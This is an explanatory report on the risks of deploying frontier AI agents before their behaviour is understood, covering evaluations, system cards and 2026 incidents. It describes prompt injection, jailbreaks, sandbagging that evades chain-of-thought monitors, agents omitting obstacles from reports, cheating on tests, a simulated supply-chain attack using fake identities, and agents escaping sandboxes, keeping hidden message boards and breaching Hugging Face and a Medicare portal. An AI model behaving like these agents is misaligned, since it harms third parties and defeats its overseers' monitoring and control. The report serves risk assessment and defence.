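# Security risks of deploying frontier AI models before their behaviour is well understood

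## What does it mean to deploy a model before its behaviour is understood?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train and release such models, and businesses and public bodies often start using a new one within days or weeks. At that point nobody, including the company that trained it, has seen much of how it behaves in real work. The security risk comes from giving the model access to accounts, files and customers at this stage.

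A company with a shared customer inbox and a database of customer records might buy an assistant that reads each incoming email, drafts a reply and changes the record when the customer asks, for example to update an address or cancel an order. The developer is the company that trained the assistant's model, and the deploying organisation is the company with the inbox. Products of this kind already exist. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, OpenAI advertises updating customer records and drafting summaries in a user's email.

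A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software called a harness connects it to tools, so that it can take a series of actions. In the office, the harness passes each email to the model, supplies the company's standing instructions, keeps a memory of earlier work and holds the permissions for the database. When the model outputs a request to change a record, the harness makes the change. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes the same components (model, tools, outside data, memory, planning). The harness can also limit the damage a model does. If the harness can read the database but not write to it, the assistant cannot damage a record, however strangely the model behaves.

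Developers evaluate their models before release, using structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. They report the results in a system card, a document on the model's tests, risks and safeguards that comes out at or near release. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, has chapters on biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities, on the model's ability to improve AI systems, and on threat modelling. OpenAI published it on 17 November 2026, the day it launched the two models the card covers, so customers who adopted either model that morning would not have had time to read it first.

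A model is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. For example, a company that wants complaints answered might instruct its assistant to keep the inbox empty, and the assistant might archive the complaints without answering them.

### Three kinds of unknown

"We don't know how it behaves" can refer to what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what an outsider can get it to do. The company in the example could understand one of these well and be badly wrong about another.

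A capability is something a model can do when asked and given help. The company may not know whether its assistant can avoid confusing two customers called J. Smith. Capabilities are easy to overestimate. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's own ranking, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

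Companies can also underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI describes the two GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, as its most capable released models for cybersecurity tasks, in a system card passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If a company builds an email assistant on one of them, it places that skill next to its customer database, even if it has no interest in hacking. Safeguards may prevent the skill from being used, but the company then depends on them working.

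A propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted in a given situation. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a press report about an AI assistant in a gym-booking system. The user wanted a class, and the assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and took another customer off a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and which the assistant could not reverse. Taking a name off a list requires little capability, but the user did not know beforehand that the assistant would do it.

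Propensities also differ between models from the same developer, and newer models do not always behave better. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI reported these results in a sales announcement and tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards that customers get, so 48% is not a rate to expect in an office. The gap is still large, and it suggests that the newer model is safer in this respect. However, according to a summary quoted by thezvi, OpenAI found that both models in the later GPT-6.2 release performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. An office assistant with this tendency could report a cleared backlog without mentioning twelve emails it could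 not open, and a manager who read only its reports, not the logs, would not find out.

The remaining unknown is how easily outsiders can manipulate the model. The assistant reads whatever anyone sends to the inbox. Somebody can write an ordinary complaint and add, further down, an instruction to forward the last fifty messages to an outside address. The model receives both this instruction and the company's own instructions as text, and it may follow the wrong one. Placing text in material a model reads so that it follows an outsider's instructions is called prompt injection. One example in the joint guide is phishing emails that induce an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

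A new version can also be worse than the old one at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model past its own refusals. OpenAI saw such regressions in GPT-6.2 and adjusted what the models refuse; thezvi considers the problem partly mitigated. Jailbreaks normally come from the user and prompt injections from a third party's text, so good results against one are only weak evidence of how well a model resists the other.

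Distinguishing these failures matters because any of them could produce the same database log entry, "record deleted". The assistant may have confused two customers, removed a duplicate nobody asked it to touch, or followed instructions in a stranger's email. A more capable model might fix the confusion but not the other two problems. Narrower permissions limit the damage in every case, which is presumably part of why official advice emphasises them so heavily.

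### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

If the company had bought a conventional program instead, a programmer would have written a rule that replaces the old address with the new one when a message comes from the address on file and contains a completed form. A reviewer can read that rule, test it on sample forms, and conclude that the program will handle later forms the same way. If the rule changes, the vendor normally issues a new version. Security reviews of software rely largely on inferences like these, each of which is less reliable for a model.

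A model's code does not specify its behaviour. Nobody wrote a rule for how an assistant handles an angry email. Training adjusted a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs scored well, and a reviewer who read every line of the program that runs those numbers would learn almost nothing about how the assistant handles that email. The five countries' agencies write that AI systems may develop capabilities their designers "did not explicitly program or anticipate", which makes it difficult to fully assess the security risks before deployment. Plain-language instructions do not fully specify the behaviour either. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require a restart. The instruction was clear, but it left out what a human administrator would have taken for granted.

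The same input can also give different outputs. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one partly at random, so the same email can be handled differently on different days. The UK Defence Journal, in its coverage of British advice on agents, describes their behaviour as dependent on outputs that are probabilistic and not fully predetermined. Testers therefore repeat their tests. According to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra gave the right answer on all five of five attempts for 62.5% of the questions in a benchmark about real spreadsheets and reports. A model with a 90% chance of getting a question right on each independent attempt will get it right five times in a row only about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). For an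 office that handles the same kind of request every day, the five-attempt test is more realistic than a single attempt.

Turning the randomness down makes the model treat identical emails more uniformly, but customers do not send identical emails, and nothing in the code guarantees that the model will treat similar emails similarly.

Finally, a provider can change the model behind an unchanged interface. Epoch's database has separate entries for the versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that ChatGPT used in January and March 2025, though users would have seen the same product under the same name. Substitution can also happen within a single piece of work. When OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 122 professional tasks, Fable's score covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine that used a fallback model. An organisation that tests only Fable 5.2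 before deployment will not have tested the fallback. Customers can get some protection by requesting a dated version, so it is worth checking before signing a contract whether the developer offers one.

Conventional software raises some of the same problems. Large systems can behave in ways their authors did not expect, and vendors update online software overnight without asking. The agencies hold that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and that organisations should secure them within their existing cybersecurity frameworks. The harness is ordinary software, and a reviewer can inspect its permissions, credentials and logs in the usual way. The important difference is that reviewers cannot infer what an AI system will do from reading its code and seeing it pass tests, as they generally can with conventional software.

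### Releases outpace study

If people have to learn a model's behaviour by observing it, they need time, and they have little before the next model arrives. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and records which model leads. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, 17 models led in turn, for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days.

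The leading model has changed at least twice since then. GPT-6 Astra took the lead in September 2026 with a score of 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By late October it shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it set a new record of 174, against a revised 169 for GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Counting these two changes but not the tie, there have been at least 19 leaders since GPT-4. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 eight days after Fable 5.2 was released.

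Some of these changes are small. Epoch AI counts a new leader after any increase, even one within the margin of error, and its newer method gives GPT-6 Astra only a 72% probability of being more capable than Opus 5.5. The count is therefore a poor guide to how often capability rises sharply. But the size of the lead hardly matters to a security reviewer, because even a model that is better by half a point is a different model, with its own propensities that someone has to study afresh.

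Procurement and security reviews vary widely in length, but assume one takes three months and starts on the day a leading model comes out. At the median pace, the model would lose the top spot in week seven, and its successor would be about a week from losing it when the review ends in week thirteen. By the end of a six-month review, there would be three newer leaders on the market. Some customers do not wait at all. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes a statement from a customer that was integrating the model into Devin, a coding agent, on launch day.

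Organisations do not have to adopt each new model when it is released. A model that lost the lead last spring works as well as it did then, and outsiders have had months to find its faults. However, waiting can reduce security as well as productivity. If OpenAI's comparison holds up, a company that stayed with GPT-5.6 Sol out of caution kept a model more likely to exceed its authorisation than the newer one. Developers' pre-release tests can inform the decision to upgrade or wait but cannot settle it, because agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

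### One's own model, and other people's

Official warnings about "frontier AI" are often about attackers who use AI rather than the risks of deploying it. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) concerns malicious actors who use such models to find and exploit software vulnerabilities faster than before. The heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (the same five countries as in the joint guide) warned in June that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years". The title of Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) shows that they meant attacks using AI. A joint statement from the UK's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury likewise concerns capabilities that amplify threats to firms if used maliciously.

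A company faces that risk even if it never buys an AI product, and the remedies are familiar, such as patching faster and exposing fewer systems to the internet. The second risk comes from the company's own assistant. It begins when the company connects the assistant to the inbox, and the company controls how far it extends. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre addressed this second risk on 4 August, after models under evaluation had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet. The UK Defence Journal reported that the centre's chief technology officer called for real-time oversight and said that detection after the fact would not be enough.

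The risk from attackers and the risk from a company's own model overlap when an outsider plants instructions in an email to attack the company through its assistant. The two risks can also support opposite decisions about how soon to deploy a model. NCSC New Zealand encourages defenders to check their code with AI and to consider frontier models for strengthening it. A security team worried about attackers has a good reason to want the newest model quickly, but it would then be giving the least-studied model available access to its source code.

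## Why does testing before release leave behaviour uncertain?

Even the least-studied model on the market has been studied a good deal. Before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it re-ran more than 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks with the new model. It also used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers these tests, many others, and the work of at least five outside organisations.

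A buyer can learn a lot from such a document. But every tester observes the model for a limited time in an artificial setup, then has to infer how it will behave in an office where nobody has tested it. That inference is weaker than a buyer might assume from the number of results, mostly for reasons that OpenAI and its testers state themselves.

### Who tests, and what they get to see

Developers do most of the testing because they have the model first and can inspect all of it, including versions from the middle of training. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities and, increasingly, for misbehaviour. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so the developer decides whether AISI sees a model early. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), worked together on pre-deployment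 tests of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In July 2026, they published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

Developers also bring in specialist firms and nonprofits. For GPT-6 Astra, Irregular tested hacking ability, Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage, SecureBio covered biology, and Gray Swan tried prompt injections. Four private companies attacked the safeguards.

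Some of these testers get access that customers don't. According to OpenAI, SecureBio received a version of the model without the usual refusals, and the companies attacking the safeguards could tell at which stage a filter had stopped them. Their time is more limited. Apollo had three days, including two with fast access to a near-final version whose reasoning it could read. It could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for that comparison. AISI did not finish testing how well monitors would catch the model when it works as an agent, which is how most companies would want to use it.

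### A score depends on how hard the testers try

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring the ability out. Efforts to bring it out, called elicitation, include better prompts and tools, more attempts and more computing time. Scores also depend heavily on the harness, which is the software around the model, so a test measures the model and harness together. OpenAI writes that its capability tests "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities", and that longer runs or a different harness could reveal more.

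Models process text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and testers usually cap how many a model may use. In the spring of 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks with a cap of 100 million tokens. Performance was still improving at the cap, and AISI expected it to improve further with more tokens. The test therefore did not establish the limit of the model's ability.

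Account settings can change a test result even more. OpenAI gives vetted security teams a configuration called Daybreak Blue, which permits more hacking-related work. With this configuration, GPT-6 Astra completed 92% of requests to write a demonstration attack on a known weakness, compared with 2.4% without it.

Refusals also make test scores harder to interpret. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions and a warning threshold of 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The model's true ability lies somewhere between those scores, so the test doesn't establish whether it has crossed the threshold.

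Testers even formed different impressions of the model's upper limit. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but never broke into a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI's own experts gave the model web access, source code and up to 64 helper agents, and asked it to break a widely used, hardened browser. It had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and the model needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. The two results aren't directly comparable because the targets differ, but someone who had read only Irregular's would have placed the model's limit lower than someone who had read only OpenAI's.

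An organisation that deploys a model does its own elicitation, though it usually doesn't call it that. Each tool, document store or helper agent it adds to the harness may bring out behaviour that no tester saw.

### Hard tests run out

A test can distinguish a strong model from a stronger one only while both still fail some of it. The Decoder reported that every current frontier model had been able to fully solve AISI's basic cyber tasks since at least February 2026. OpenAI has retired two tests it used to judge whether a model had reached its High level of cyber capability, and two more for prompt injection, because recent models scored at or near the maximum on them.

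The replacement tests may also become too easy to measure further gains in ability. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so a more capable model could not score higher.

OpenAI also suspects that the score is too high because of contamination, meaning that the model may have seen some of these old flaws in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but recalled a different one from 2024 and used that to get in. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra still did much better than its predecessor on that version, so the gain is probably real, but testers will have to keep collecting new flaws as new models are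 released.

A model can also pass a test by cheating. AISI defines cheating as an action that serves the task's goal but falls outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit prohibition. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). If nobody catches the cheating, the test result overstates what the model can do and hides its tendency to cheat.

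### Models can behave differently under test

Tests of a model's propensities are meant to show how it behaves in ordinary use, but the model may detect clues that it is being tested and behave differently, as drivers do when they pass a speed camera. Such clues are hard to remove. In an April 2026 experiment, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed test environment and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of the human operators was.

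Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers mostly measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks to that effect. At a high reasoning setting, Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50.6% at the maximum setting.

Apollo's findings on conduct were otherwise encouraging. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo told OpenAI that low rates of misbehaviour gave no substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the model had often recognised the test and the testing period was short. This caution seems right despite the 200-fold improvement, since a model that behaves well only when its reasoning mentions a test would produce the same numbers.

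OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by making its tests more realistic. When it re-ran employees' coding tasks, it kept each real conversation up to a certain point, then had the new model write the next turn while another AI model imitated the tools' responses. A third model, asked to pick the genuine version from each pair, chose the imitation 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Even so, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.

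In this simulation, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, meaning conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. To check whether awareness of being tested explained the difference, OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had mentioned a test. The newer model still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that the model only behaved better because it knew it was being tested, but the check could not remove cases where a model suspected a test without saying so.

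Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI points out that a model may act carelessly because it has wrongly concluded that its environment isn't real. So a buyer can't tell from a high rate of awareness whether the score is too high or too low.

### Written reasoning has become a poorer guide

Recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Reading it has been one of the best tools for the problems above, because testers can see when a model writes that it took a shortcut or suspected a test, instead of guessing from its actions. OpenAI says that reading the chain of thought works less well on GPT-6 Astra than on earlier models.

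Part of the change is that the model's written reasoning is shorter, is sometimes empty, and often omits the evidence a monitor would need. The model also relies less on written reasoning. AISI measured the difficulty, in minutes of work, of competition maths problems that each model could solve half the time without writing out its reasoning. The result was 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though AISI warns that the newer model may have seen some of the problems before.

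The model can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models ordinary questions along with instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was around a thousand tokens long, GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI asked a history question and told the model to think about anything else. The model wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug in its reasoning, then answered the question correctly.

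The consequence for testing is clearest in OpenAI's experiments on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. OpenAI instructed models to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of GPT-6 Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring system, which also sees the model's actions, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concludes that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

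OpenAI had told the model to cheat in these experiments, and there is no sign that GPT-6 Astra sandbags without being told to. When OpenAI instructed the model to attack a planted target, a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. Customers should expect monitoring to catch a conspicuous action, such as deleting a database, more reliably than work that is subtly worse than the model could have produced.

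Customers will often see even less of the model's reasoning than testers do. During AISI's tests, the ordinary API sometimes left out summaries of that reasoning, and on long simulated cyber tasks up to 80% of them were missing.

### AISI's simulated supply-chain attack

A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target relies on, for example by hiding malicious code in a free library that many programs use. AISI built a test around earlier incidents in which models had attacked real open-source projects. It gave the model a difficult cybersecurity exercise, told it that previous attempts had failed, and left what appeared to be an internet connection open. Other language models generated the response to every command, so nothing could reach a real network. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking.

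GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In such an attack, described in Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model wrote malicious code, invented identities, earned trust with harmless contributions, and posted supportive comments from other fake accounts until the simulated reviewer accepted the code.

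It often asked permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. An office that relies on its agent to check before doing anything drastic should therefore make sure a person answers.

The model attacked far less often when its instructions were clear. In the figures AISI gave OpenAI for the system card, it attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% is well below the later figure of 29.2%. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out and may have changed the scenarios or the counting, so it is safer to rely on the ranking of the models than on either percentage.

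OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within their authorised target produced the opposite ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked a planted server it had no permission to touch, and GPT-6 Astra never did. One possible explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol is too weak to complete a long deception. Another is that OpenAI penalises unauthorised actions in training, and the effect may have carried over to a planted server but not to an open-source project. OpenAI had cautioned that a rate of zero on two planted services is limited evidence about other tasks. AISI's result seems to weaken the case for upgrading from GPT-5.6 Sol on safety grounds.

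AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its test. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning frequently mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If the model attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real work. However, in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. AISI concludes only that the model could possibly attempt the same attack outside a simulation.

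AISI ran the test before the model's release. OpenAI included a summary in the system card on launch day, and AISI published its own account 25 days later, on 28 September. Customers who read the system card could therefore have known from launch day that the model sometimes did this. But the summary gave no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a comparison with that model would have mattered most to anyone deciding whether to upgrade.

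### Zero Energy

AISI's other result, on capability, comes from Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes its defences, which include single sign-on, encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on individual machines and a separate workstation for administrators. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted route for the attacker.

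Each model started from one machine with network access and no login, and had to obtain the stored password data of the top administrator in the research part of the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the simulation and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

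Test results depend heavily on elicitation, including how many tokens a model is allowed to use. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. Its fastest run cost about $50, or roughly 22 million tokens at that price. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, a limit it had used for some older models, it would probably have recorded no successes and reported that the network had withstood the attacks.

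AISI attached many caveats to the result, including several test conditions that favoured the attacker. It had disabled the models' safeguards. No security team was watching, the software lacked recent patches, and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation. An error in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant them to work towards. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned, in remarks quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team.

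The results may also understate what the models can do. AISI regards them as a minimum, because a better harness or human guidance could improve them. Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. It seems safe to conclude that the two newer models have a capability GPT-5.6 Sol lacked, but the results seem to be weak evidence of how either would fare against a particular company.

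When AISI published the result on 1 December, companies that had adopted OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at launch had been running it for two weeks. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had been out for nearly three months. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the public version has stricter safeguards.

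Both AISI tests also gave up some realism for much greater safety. AISI had earlier given agents live internet access to bring conditions closer to a human attacker's, and some took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. It ran Zero Energy without internet access and fully simulated the supply-chain test. These precautions give a model more clues that it is in a test.

### Why none of this certifies a customer's use

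Outside testers mostly look for harms that would matter to a whole country, such as help with weapons, serious hacking or sabotage of AI research. AISI does not check whether an assistant confuses two customers with the same name. The closest test in the system card is OpenAI's test of realistic workplace applications, including email and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-6 Astra produced an unintended harmful outcome in 3.0% of these deliberately tricky cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 8.0%.

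Those figures apply to agents given OpenAI's confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user. Without it, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate was 18.8%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% instead of 7.4%. A company that writes its own instructions for an agent could see rates close to those with or without the policy, or outside that range. The policy made much less difference to GPT-6 Astra, but the model's rate of leaking data was slightly higher with the policy (4.5%) than without it (4.3%). The instructions apparently did not reduce data leaks, the failure a company with a customer database would fear most.

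The safeguards around a model also vary, so two companies using the same model can have different protection. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned actions in its own products, but not in Chat Completions, one of its programming interfaces. In some uses of another interface, the Responses API, the monitoring can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the work.

A model's documentation can also change after release. OpenAI logged six revisions to the GPT-6 Astra card in the month after launch, correcting some health scores and adding two smaller models. One revision, on 9 September, expanded the section on alignment to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. A security team that read the card only on launch day would have missed this warning.

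### The case for relying on tests anyway

Someone who trusts the process could take confidence from the fact that most of the evidence above comes from developers and their chosen testers. On the day it began selling the model, OpenAI published the decline in readable reasoning, Apollo's refusal to vouch for its own low numbers, and AISI's finding about supply-chain attacks. Few software vendors publish anything comparable about their own products.

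Testing also improves models before customers get them. In December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, described the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) work with developers to find and fix weaknesses before wide use. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

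GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of safety tests being more than publicity, because OpenAI gave up the launch of a flagship product over the results. The company had planned to release the model to the public in October 2026 but shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Punto Informatico connects the decision with AISI's concern that safeguards adequate for GPT-6 Astra might not be enough for later models.

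A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one, though. A failure shows that the model can leave its authorised scope, while a pass shows only that it stayed in scope with that harness and budget, perhaps with some recognition that the situation was artificial. The company that wants to sell the model also decides whether to hold it back, and a bad result does not always prevent a release. OpenAI knew before launch that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked out-of-scope targets in AISI's simulation, but released it after judging that training, filters and monitoring would contain the problem.

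## What have frontier agents done outside their instructions?

A simulated attack does not show whether an agent would do the same to a real target. Since the spring of 2026, however, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have entered real computer systems without authorisation, and agents that AISI was testing have tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

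Nearly all of these agents were in tests or training, several with their safeguards off, so a company can't use these cases to estimate how often its own assistant will fail. They are better evidence of how agents get past limits that people thought were firm, and of how long it can take anyone to notice.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. An unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol caused most of the trouble. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. But the agents could use an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. OpenAI had also left out some of the safeguards its customers get, because it wanted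 to measure what the models could do.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training began leaving one another messages in the package service in May, and one of them used the service to get onto the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity late that month, but the managers who handled an outage of the service in early July didn't know about the message board. OpenAI rebuilt the service, incidentally erasing the messages, and resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

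The agents searched for ExploitGym answers on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 10 July, an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts, which were publicly visible online. From the next day, agents used these credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run code on dozens of the company's servers. They took internal credentials and a limited amount of private data, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Agents then gained full control of a cluster of machines on OpenAI's own research network.

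Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

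OpenAI also let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate at its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned there in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Greenblatt writes that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, and that they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. They had read online that the program also checked whether an agent had exploited the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

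Fortune (2026) reported that the investigators covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to examine. They therefore left out the early signs in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own network. The omission matters because OpenAI failed to act on several warnings before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the evidence about those weeks comes mainly from OpenAI.

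OpenAI's agents had also used public websites as message boards. For about six weeks they took over DseWiki, a small German-language programming wiki, and posted answers and tips on avoiding detection. TechSpot reported that outside researchers discovered this in late August, months after it happened, and reconstructed around 18,000 posts. OpenAI acknowledged the behaviour and said the industry lacked clear standards for disclosing such episodes, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the agents had reached at least a dozen other sites.

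### The Medicare statistics portal

In June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it had internet access.

The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked its access to some information, it found a way to run commands on the server without logging in. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

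The known harm was small. The portal held aggregate statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor," according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

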